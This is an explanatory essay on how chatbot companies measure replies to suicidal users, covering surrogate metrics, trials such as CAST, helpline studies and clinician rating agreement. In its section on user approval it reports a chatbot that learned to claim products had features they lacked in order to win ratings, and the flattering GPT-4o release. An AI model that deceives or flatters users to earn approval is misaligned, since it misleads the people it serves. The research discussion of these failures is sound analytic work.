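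Suppose a company tests two replies to users who have declined outside help. One keeps recommending a helpline. The other is gentler and presses the user less to call. Some users call, some leave the app, and the rest stay and keep talking. The last column gives the share of each of these three groups who attempt suicide within a year. Within each group, that share is the same for both replies. All the numbers are invented.

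| | Persistent referral | Gentler reply | Attempt risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a helpline | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| Leaves the app | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Stays and keeps talking | 61% | 79% | 2% |

Persistent referral leads to half as many calls again, and callers have the lowest risk. But it also doubles the number of people who leave, who have the highest. The overall attempt rates are

persistent referral: 0.09 × 1% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.61 × 2% = 2.51%

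gentler reply: 0.06 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.79 × 2% = 2.24%.

Among 100,000 users, persistent referral produces 3,000 more calls but also 270 more attempts, so a company that judged the replies by calls would choose the more dangerous one.

This is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Here they require that callers do better than non-callers under each reply, that persistent referral doesn't reduce calls, and that neither callers nor non-callers do worse under persistent referral than under the gentler reply. The first two hold, but the third fails because non-callers have an attempt rate of 2.66% under persistent referral and 2.32% under the gentler reply. A company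 that records calls but not attempts can check only the second condition.

Evidence that calling a helpline prevents suicide wouldn't remove the danger. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that the surrogate paradox can occur even when the proxy is strongly correlated with the outcome, or is known to improve it on average. In the example, the calls may well save lives, but fewer than are lost because persistent referral drives people away.

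A surrogate index based only on calls would make the same mistake. If the company estimated it from users who had received the gentler reply, the index would assign a risk of 1% to callers and 2.32% to everyone else. It would then predict that persistent referral lowers the attempt rate from 2.24% to 2.20%. Adding a second proxy, whether the user left, would give the right answer only if the company knew that 4% of those who leave attempt suicide, and the company can no longer observe those users. If the rate among them were below 2.2%, persistent referral would be the better reply.

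The index can also fail when the reply affects users only through calls. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, explains that an unrecorded factor may influence both the proxy and the outcome. Suppose calling doesn't change anyone's risk of an attempt, and the 6% who call after the gentler reply are the users most willing to accept help. Their risk is 1%, and everyone else's is 2.32%. Persistent referral persuades another 3% to call, but their risk stays at 2.32%. The attempt rate is 2.24% under both replies. The index still predicts a fall to 2.20%, because it assigns the additional callers the same 1% risk as the willing ones.

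### The heart-rhythm drugs

Cardiologists encountered a deadly case of the paradox in the 1980s. People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these beats are a warning sign of sudden death. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, drugs that suppressed these beats were approved because of that effect, before trials had measured deaths.

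The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients and checked the effect with portable heart monitors. In 1,727 patients, one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

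After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

Every patient in the comparison had already responded well according to the proxy. If the study had ended with the heart monitor results, the drugs would have looked successful in three quarters of the patients. Milder events would not have revealed the danger either, since fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The researchers also did not know why the drugs were killing people, so careful reasoning about the mechanism might not have prevented the mistake.

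CAST revealed the harm because it counted deaths in both groups. Fewer than 1,500 patients were enough because 3% of those on placebo died within ten months. Suicide is far rarer, even among people who have told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, so a comparable trial would have to be much larger.

### What online platforms have found

Companies that run large websites routinely use proxies because they test most changes for a few days or weeks but want to know the effects over months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a daylong workshop on this problem with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities.

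The participants' experience is mostly reassuring. They largely agreed that changes rarely have a good effect at first and a bad one later, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

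Many of the exceptions involve the quality of what users see. Facebook weakened its ranking rules against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. When Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Participants said reversals are also more common in pricing and in games that push players to spend money.

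Repeated referrals may be more like these exceptions than like a typical website test. A user may follow a prompt today but find the chatbot tiresome by the end of the week. A user who gets a less insistent reply may not call anyone today but may trust the chatbot enough to take its advice later.

The larger difficulty is that no platform has 200 tests that recorded suicide attempts. Netflix recorded the results at both dates, so its researchers could count how often the early decision had been right. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments. A chatbot company would also have to record what happened to users in those experiments. A two-year test that measured only activity would show whether people kept using the app, and a policy could succeed on that measure by making isolated users more dependent on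 the app.

Participants also found that the best proxy is often an early version of the final outcome. To predict how active users will be in six months, for example, a platform can measure how active they are this week. The equivalent for suicide would be attempts in the first week, which the company doesn't record either. The participants warned that early versions work poorly for rare, one-time events such as travel bookings.

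Platforms also have less evidence about harmful changes because they usually stop tests that are going badly. Short tests include too many highly active users, but a chatbot company needs to know about the people who leave.

A proxy can also stop predicting the outcome it stands for when a company starts aiming for the proxy. One participant imagined a platform where people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. Sending everyone a notification every seven days could raise activity at day 7 without affecting activity at day 60. Similarly, a chatbot trained to produce helpline clicks might learn to make the link hard to avoid, and many of the extra clicks would come from people with no intention of calling.

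Chen's tests suggest that checking a proxy by tracing the outcomes of a small random sample of users can easily miss a serious error. In data from an email campaign sent to 64,000 customers, a surrogate index misestimated the effect on purchases by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A statistical test for such errors raised a warning in just 11% of runs, though it did detect a similar error in data on 14 million users. Chen recommends a method that uses the traced outcomes to correct the predictions, but this method also becomes unreliable when outcomes are rare. In one sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 85% of the time.

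Another approach is to find past experiments whose early effects resemble those of the new one, and use their later effects to predict its long-term effects. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) proposes this method and uses 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to show that both surrogacy and comparability can fail in practice. The method avoids the surrogacy assumption but requires a set of completed experiments with known long-term effects, which research on chatbots and suicide lacks.

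### User approval and simulated hindsight

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of user approval misleading a chatbot company. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a reasonable signal to use, since, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favor replies that agree with them, and training on millions of these small preferences can make the model habitually agree with users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

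The pre-release test on real users could not easily have caught the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much people used the model. All of these depend heavily on whether users like a reply, so they were likely to have the same flaw as the training signal. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over concerns about behavior even when user tests look good. Asking users about their long-term satisfaction may expose flattery that people tire of, but only those who are still alive and willing to respond can answer. The second commitment is therefore more useful for conversations about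 suicide.

When people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, they have to guess how things will turn out, so a model can earn a higher rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing among three products. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them. In ordinary training, the rating comes right after the conversation, while in hindsight training a language model first simulates what the shopper buys and whether it meets their needs, such as whether a television has the resolution they wanted. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the shopper and simulated the results. Each version used 10,000 comparisons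 between conversations. The researchers repeated the experiment with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated shoppers became more satisfied as training went on, but the real value of their choices fell. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained chatbots. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants then gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

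| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest product that meets it. The first ratings were almost identical for the chatbot that misled people and the one that helped them, so immediate approval could not distinguish the two.

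Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulator makes mistakes. The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This is a good argument about deception, but removing a reason to deceive doesn't make the simulator accurate. In the shopping example, a list of features shows whether the television has the right resolution, but there is no comparable way to tell whether someone who closes the app after a fourth referral is in more danger.

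In the invented example, a simulator that set the risk among people who leave at 1.5% instead of 4% would estimate attempt rates of 1.76% for persistent referral and 1.87% for the gentler reply. Training would then favor persistent referral, the more dangerous reply, and raters who read the simulated endings could not detect the error. A company would need real outcomes for at least some users to check the simulator. Otherwise, it would be training the chatbot on assumptions about suicide as if they were results.

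### Studies of helpline prompts

Several studies have tested prompts that encourage people to contact a helpline, and their apparent results depend strongly on the proxy used. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, offers an anonymous online test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of those who take it have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

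In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried to change this with an approach inspired by an earlier trial on the mental health app Koko. They asked people why they didn't want to talk to a counselor, and the most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough. They then randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts to see either a message that addressed their reason or the usual general advice. At the end, participants could press one button to exit or another to contact the helpline.

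Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who saw the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who saw the general advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the tailored message raised people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, and made them slightly more satisfied with the test. A company would therefore adopt the message if it measured intentions or satisfaction, but would have no reason to if it measured clicks. More people assigned to the tailored message also left before the end (40% against 34%), although chance could explain this gap.

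The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not find out whether people who pressed the button spoke to a counselor, or whether people who said they might call later did so. Either group could have been the safer one a month later.

The first of two studies in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) measured calls to a hotline as well as clicks on its advertisement. For 16 days in 2019, people in the United States who searched for terms related to suicide could see an advertisement for the national hotline. Google showed it 16,505 times, and it led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, at a cost of $13.57 per call. A call is a much better sign of seeking help than a click. But the study had no comparison group, so some callers might have found the number anyway. The study also did not follow callers after the call.

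The second study, in Australia, showed advertisements 120,881 times and recorded 6,227 clicks. These led to 1,419 "conversions", an advertising term for actions that a website's owner wants visitors to take. Here they included following a link to call a service, downloading a file, or just spending more than two minutes on the site. The researchers compare their conversion rate of 22.8% with an industry average of about 3%, but the comparison means little because a shop would not count two minutes of browsing as a sale.

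The Australian trial randomized only which page people saw after clicking an advertisement, so it could not show whether the advertisements themselves helped. Pages tailored to a visitor's age did no better than a general page, and did worse among people whose searches suggested distress but didn't mention suicide. Neither study measured suicidal thoughts or behavior.

A later comparison suggests how an average can hide opposite effects. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) compared those advertisements with new ones that mentioned suicide explicitly. The explicit advertisements had a lower overall click rate, about 3.2% compared with 5.2%. But among people whose searches were openly suicidal, the share who saw an advertisement and went on to engage with the site roughly doubled, from 1.1% to 2.1%. Anyone who looked only at the overall click rate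 would have dropped the wording that seemed to work better for the people at highest risk. The two campaigns ran about five months apart without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

Search engines also display notices with helpline numbers. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analyzed searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Among people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% later made another search related to suicide, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, and the difference was not significant. The abstract presents this as a finding about displaying the notices, but the study compared people who chose to click with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

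A comparison between search engines addresses the question more directly. Google displayed the notices in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Bing did not. In Hong Kong, 75.0% of Google users and 69.6% of Bing users searched again, compared with 75.5% and 80.1% in Taiwan. Neither difference was significant, and the two were in opposite directions. Bing users may also differ from Google users.

Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices do no harm, but their data show only that the notices had no detectable association with later searches. They did not measure calls or suicide attempts, and someone can call the number on the screen without clicking on anything. Even a clear fall in searches would have been hard to interpret. People who first searched for "kill myself" were less likely than others to look up suicide methods over the following week. The researchers suggest that some may have found the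 information they wanted and others may already have harmed themselves.

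## Expert judgment in place of outcome data

Clinicians can judge a chatbot's reply as soon as it is written, so a company that uses their judgment doesn't have to wait for outcomes or rely on clicks. Clinicians also know things that aren't in any log, such as how their own patients react to being pressed to seek help. The value of their judgment depends on whether they agree with each other and whether they are right about what happens to users. Research on chatbots has mostly measured how much clinicians agree.

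### How clinicians' views enter training

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them helped with its 2025 work on sensitive conversations. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, and others rated the safety of replies from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations. A developer can use ideal replies like these for supervised fine-tuning and safety ratings to train a reward model.

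An automated judge can apply a rubric to every reply a model drafts in training, so clinicians' views influence many more conversations through a rubric than through their own practice. If a rubric includes a psychiatrist's mistaken belief about referrals, that belief could affect everyone who tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, not just the psychiatrist's own patients.

The 71 to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians, which the company calls "fair", is hard to interpret because people also agree by chance. Two clinicians who label replies "desirable" or "undesirable" at random will agree 50% of the time if each calls half of the replies desirable, and 68% of the time if each calls 80% desirable (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

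A common correction is *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Raw agreement of 74% gives an alpha of 0.48 if half of the replies are desirable, but only 0.19 if 80% are. OpenAI reports only the raw percentages, so its figure could reflect moderate agreement beyond chance or very little.

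### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented mental health prompts, 90 from each of four language models. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the rubric and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each reply, and scored each one from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI.

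The main measure was the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or error. Researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor. Across the rated factors, the values ranged from 0.087 for the limits of AI to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores improved reliability, but to no more than 0.556 on any factor.

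Disagreement was greater where mistakes could be most dangerous. Scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The paper's abstract calls suicide and self-harm the worst category, but in the detailed results the average deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

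The psychiatrists also disagreed in consistent ways. One of them gave 92% of the replies a 2 for how well they explained the limits of AI. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4 on this factor, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of them a 2. Carelessness would not produce such a regular pattern. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that to score well, the chatbot had to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted replies that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

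Jafari and colleagues trace these differences to three clinical philosophies. The lenient psychiatrist put safety first and asked whether each reply could hurt someone. The strict one emphasized cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user. The third was most concerned with whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and worried about replies so cold that "the person closes the chat and doesn't try again". These philosophies could easily lead to different scores for the same reply. If a user has just declined a crisis line, recommending it again might satisfy a psychiatrist who puts safety first but get a low score from one who worries about users leaving the chat.

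Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to values and think more discussion would not resolve it. This seems right for the dispute over disclaimers, which is partly about what a chatbot owes its users. But it is a question of fact whether a cold reply makes people leave, and whether those who leave come to harm. The psychiatrists may disagree about both because none of them has seen the answers.

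The study is good evidence that experts can disagree badly on this task, but a weak basis for estimating how much psychiatrists disagree in general. Its three raters all trained in the United States, and each rated every reply only once, so the researchers could not measure how consistently a psychiatrist would score the same reply. Intraclass correlations are also low when the replies differ little in quality, because differences between replies then account for little of the variation in scores.

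### Higher agreement with VERA-MH

Clinicians agreed far more when they used VERA-MH, an open-source safety test from the mental health company Spring Health. In this test, one language model plays a user, another is the chatbot being tested, and a third judges the conversation against a rubric. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's ratings with those of six clinicians, three of whom rated each of 90 simulated conversations.

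The clinicians rated five aspects of each conversation: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. They rated each as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. That produced 450 sets of three ratings, or 1,350 pairs of clinicians' ratings. The two ratings differed in 229 pairs. Given how often the clinicians used each category, about 975 pairs would have differed by chance, so alpha was 1 − 229/975, or 0.77.

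| | Jafari and colleagues | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Task | Score eight factors from 1 to 5 | Check 30 items, which determine five ratings |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks | Six psychologists, counselors and therapists from one company |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
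| Overall alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Comparing VERA-MH's 0.77 directly with the range of 0.087 to 0.295 would be misleading, because that range consists of intraclass correlations for separate factors. But most of the gap remains when similar statistics are compared, as the overall alphas in the table show.

The task probably explains much of it. Clinicians can agree more easily on whether a chatbot supplied a crisis number than on whether its empathy deserves a 3 or a 4. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that breaking the rubric into a sequence of narrow questions, mostly yes or no, made clinicians more consistent with each other and with the automated judge. The conversations also varied widely in quality, which gave the clinicians clear differences to detect. About 31% of their ratings were for best practice and 24% for high potential for harm.

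Bentley and colleagues warn that the raters' agreement could also have been inflated because they worked for the same company and had the same attitude to risk. They don't know whether clinicians without such intensive training would do as well. Jafari and colleagues kept preparation short because long discussion can make experts conform to one another, so that their ratings no longer show what each would have thought independently.

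Even in VERA-MH, clinicians disagreed most about how well the user was guided to human care, with a disagreement rate of 34%. Across all five aspects, the most common disagreement was between best practice and high potential for harm, the opposite ends of the scale. This is partly because a single serious fault is enough for the worst rating under the rubric, so clinicians who differ on one item can give very different ratings.

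The automated judge did about as well as another clinician. Agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81 with GPT-4o as the judge and between 0.77 and 0.82 with three other models. When the same model judged the same conversations five times, its ratings barely changed. But depending on the model, the judges missed 15% to 23% of the cases that most clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. A company that trained against such a judge could therefore teach its chatbot to give the kinds of harmful reply the judge misses.

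### Why agreement is not enough

The VERA-MH rubric classifies failing to provide crisis resources when a user needs them as having high potential for harm, and a repetitive style as suboptimal with low potential for harm. This ranking is a judgment about what happens to users, and clinicians can apply it consistently even if it is wrong. For example, they would probably agree almost perfectly on the number of repeated referrals, whether the rubric rewarded or penalized repetition.

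Agreement between raters matters because a rating that depends mostly on who gave it can't be a good guide to anything. But several raters can share the same mistake, especially if they trained in the same schools and read the same guidelines. Belli and colleagues built their test to measure safety, not effectiveness, and Bentley and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether the test's results carry over to what happens to real users.

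### What the log leaves unchanged

Clinicians could update their beliefs as conversations accumulate, but the log can correct only some of those beliefs. An *expert prior* is what clinicians believe about the effects of a reply before they see any outcome data. Let θ be the rate of suicide attempts among users whom the company traces, and k the number of times higher that rate is among users it can't trace. If the company traces a share s of users, the overall attempt rate is

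θ · [s + (1 − s) k].

If the company has enough users, it can estimate s and θ precisely from the log, but the log contains no information about k, because k concerns people whose outcomes are missing.

A clinician's prior covers both unknowns, and one can write it as p(θ) · p(k | θ). The last factor is what the clinician would believe about k if they already knew θ. The probability of the data D depends only on θ, so Bayes' rule gives

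p(θ, k | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ) · p(k | θ).

Dividing by the updated belief about θ leaves

p(k | θ, D) = p(k | θ).

More conversations don't change what the clinician believes about the untraced users for any given rate among traced users. The log can still change the clinician's overall view of k, but only through a link between k and θ that the clinician already believed in. For instance, the clinician might assume that a low rate among traced users means the most desperate people have left. New data would then change the clinician's estimate of k without testing that assumption.

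Two experts could hold opposite beliefs that both fit the invented log. After Reply A, which repeats the recommendation of outside help, the company traced 20% of users, and 5% of the traced users attempted suicide. After Reply B, which drops the recommendation, it traced 30%, and 4% of the traced users did. Dr. Lee believes in World 1, where users the company could not trace do well after Reply A and badly after Reply B. Dr. Novak believes in World 2, where the reverse is true.

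| | Dr. Lee | Dr. Novak |
|---|---|---|
| k for Reply A | 0.4 | 2 |
| k for Reply B | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempt rate with Reply A | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Attempt rate with Reply B | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| Better reply | A | B |

Both doctors accept every number in the log, and neither makes an error in reasoning. If more data showed that the rate among traced users of Reply A is 3% and not 5%, Dr. Lee would lower the estimate for Reply A from 2.6% to 1.6%, and Dr. Novak would lower it from 9.0% to 5.4%, but they would still disagree about k as much as before.

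Being unsure which doctor is right doesn't remove the problem either. A third clinician who thinks the two doctors are equally likely to be right will still think so no matter how large the log gets.

In this sense, a company has to rely on somebody's judgment. Even if it leaves out the untraced users, it is assuming that k is 1 for both replies. Asking clinicians at least makes the assumption explicit and leaves it to people with relevant experience. But the company can't then cite its millions of conversations as support for the clinicians' view, because those conversations are also consistent with the opposite view.

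### How clinical expectations have fared

Studies that did record outcomes can make clinicians' beliefs about missing outcomes more or less credible. One of the largest, *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022), randomized 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire at four US health systems.

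The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, describes two programs that added to patients' usual care, mostly through online messages. In care management, staff contacted patients, assessed their risk and helped them get the recommended follow-up care. The other program taught skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment that helps people tolerate distress and manage strong emotions. Patients took interactive lessons online, and a coach sent reminders and encouragement. The health systems assigned patients automatically, without first asking them to join a trial, and the researchers used medical, insurance and state records to identify later self-harm and deaths.

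Physician's Weekly, a medical news outlet, reports that over 18 months, patients offered skills training had a 29% higher rate of fatal or nonfatal self-harm than those in usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). For care management, the hazard ratio was 1.07, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.37. Both programs were lighter versions of established kinds of care, and it would have been reasonable to expect them to help, or at worst to have no effect.

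The evidence that skills training caused harm is inconclusive. The ratio was 1.34 (interval 0.94 to 1.91) for severe self-harm alone and 1.17 (interval 0.97 to 1.41) for a broader definition of self-harm. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference. But the three results together make a worthwhile benefit unlikely, since the most favorable end of any interval is a 6% reduction. Simon and colleagues conclude in Psychiatric News (2022) that these low-intensity versions were no better than usual care in these health systems, and that this is not an argument against identifying and treating patients at risk.

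Care management somewhat resembles a chatbot that keeps recommending outside help, in that both encourage people to use other services. The trial found no sign that care management reduced self-harm, but its results may not apply to chatbot users. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, reports that few participants engaged with the programs and that all of them already had access to specialist care. Someone who has told only a chatbot might gain more from a referral. Low engagement is a weaker objection to applying the results to chatbots, because a chatbot company also needs to know what happens when it offers help that many people ignore.

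Two smaller trials, both described in the review *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care*, also gave results that a sensible clinician might not have predicted. Bennewith and colleagues tested whether general practitioners could prevent repeated self-harm by inviting patients to see them after an episode. Within six weeks, 58% of patients saw their doctor with the intervention and 56.9% without it, and the intervention did not reduce repeated self-harm overall. The odds of repetition were 0.57 times as high with the intervention among patients who had harmed themselves before the episode that brought them into the study, and 1.32 times as high among those who had not. Subgroup results are often due to chance, but if these are real, the invitation helped patients with a history of self-harm and harmed those without one.

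In the other trial, Grimholt and colleagues tested extra follow-up by general practitioners. Patients in the intervention group saw their doctor more often, and 93.1% were satisfied with the doctor's attention to personal issues, compared with 59.4% in the control group. Their scores for suicidal thoughts were not significantly better than the control group's. A clinician who judged the program by watching the consultations would probably have approved of it.

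*Single-session debriefing* after trauma is a better-known example of a treatment that did not work as hoped. A counselor meets with someone soon after an accident, assault or disaster to talk through what happened and how they felt. It seemed humane and sensible, and organizations offered it widely. In 2002, Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed 15 randomized trials for the Cochrane Collaboration and found that a single session did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. In one trial with a year of follow-up, the odds of the disorder were about 2.5 times as high among people who had received debriefing. They recommended ending compulsory debriefing.

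These debriefing trials show that an intervention can be kind, plausible and popular with professionals without helping, and that the people who deliver it may not notice. Most trauma survivors recover on their own, so a counselor who debriefs everyone will see most clients get better. Debriefing is not a treatment for suicidal thoughts, so the trials can't show that a chatbot should avoid talking about suicidal thoughts.

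Outcome data have given more support to clinicians' expectations about *safety planning*, in which a clinician and a patient write down the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, and people and services to contact in a crisis. A 2018 study by Stanley, Brown and colleagues tested safety plans combined with at least two follow-up phone calls in emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Over six months, 3.0% of the 1,186 patients who received the plan and the calls showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of the 454 patients who received usual care.

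This is encouraging, but the design was weaker than that of Simon's trial. The researchers compared patients at five hospitals that used the program with patients at four that did not, without randomizing patients or hospitals. The hospitals may have differed in their patients, their other services or their record-keeping. Only 60 patients in total showed suicidal behavior. The program may well work, but this study is weaker evidence for clinical expectation than Simon's trial is against it.

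Nobody can calculate a success rate for clinicians from these cases, because people remember and cite surprises more than confirmations. The researchers also tested specific programs without first asking a panel of clinicians to predict the results. The cases do suggest that a company should expect some of the replies clinicians recommend to have no effect, and a few to do harm. Simon's trial, which tested inexpensive help delivered online to a large number of people, is the closest to a chatbot company's situation and should worry the company most.

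### Estimating recoveries that nobody saw

Doctors who treat patients after cardiac arrest have asked experts directly about outcomes that nobody observed. Many of these patients remain in a coma. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. The death then appears to confirm the poor prognosis. Something similar could happen with chatbots if clinicians judged a style of reply too dangerous and companies trained chatbots to avoid it, because later logs would contain no evidence that could show the clinicians were wrong.

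Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts about 1,431 patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support, after other organs failed, or after their heart stopped again. The experts met in groups of three or four, examined each patient's scans and history, and could ask questions. Each then separately estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. The work took 1,032 hours of the experts' time.

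The experts gave most patients a very low chance, but they often disagreed about whether there was any chance at all. In 36.2% of cases, all the experts put the chance below 1%, a threshold doctors consider important when deciding whether to continue treatment. In 15.9%, all put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 47.9% they disagreed about whether it reached 1%. Experts from the hospital that treated the patients gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere, so local habits may affect what doctors consider possible.

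Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the estimates to train models that predict recovery. They had 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 68% of whom recovered, and 1,429 patients with only the experts' estimates. Their training method minimizes

L = L(known) + λ · L(expert).

L(known) measures errors on patients with known outcomes. L(expert) is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate for patients whose outcomes are unknown. λ sets how closely the model must follow the experts. Shen and colleagues varied λ and another setting, which gives extra weight to patients known not to have recovered.

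| | Known outcomes only | Moderate use of experts | Strong use of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, known outcomes (1 is perfect) | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.884 |
| Squared error, known outcomes (0 is perfect) | 0.116 | 0.230 | 0.407 |
| Average gap from experts' estimates | 41 points | 12 points | 5 points |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model gives a patient who recovered a higher probability of recovery than one who did not. All three models score almost the same, so a hospital that checked only this measure would think they were equally good. But for patients whose recovery nobody could observe, the model trained only on known outcomes differs from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points, while the model that follows the experts most closely differs by 5.

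Neither extreme is clearly right. The model trained on known outcomes learned mostly from patients who recovered, so its predictions for the others are probably far too optimistic. The model that follows the experts most closely gives low probabilities of recovery even to many patients who did recover, and its squared error of 0.407 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone. Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as the truth, and no further analysis of the same patients could show how much weight to give them. Choosing λ is similar to choosing between Dr. Lee and Dr. Novak.

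A chatbot company could use the same approach by asking clinicians to estimate what happened to users who stopped writing. The clinicians would have much less to work with, often a few pages of text from someone the company can't identify. Elmer's experts had brain scans, electrical recordings and a complete hospital history, and they still disagreed on almost half of the cases.

Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered among the cases they showed the experts. They hid the outcomes and didn't tell the experts that these cases were different, so that they could compare the estimates with what had happened. They also showed the experts 34 cases again at least a year later to check their consistency. A company that knows a few outcomes could mix those conversations in with the others in the same way. This would expose clinicians who are badly wrong about traced users, although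 it could not prove that the rest are right about untraced ones.

### Averaging, keeping disagreement or writing rules

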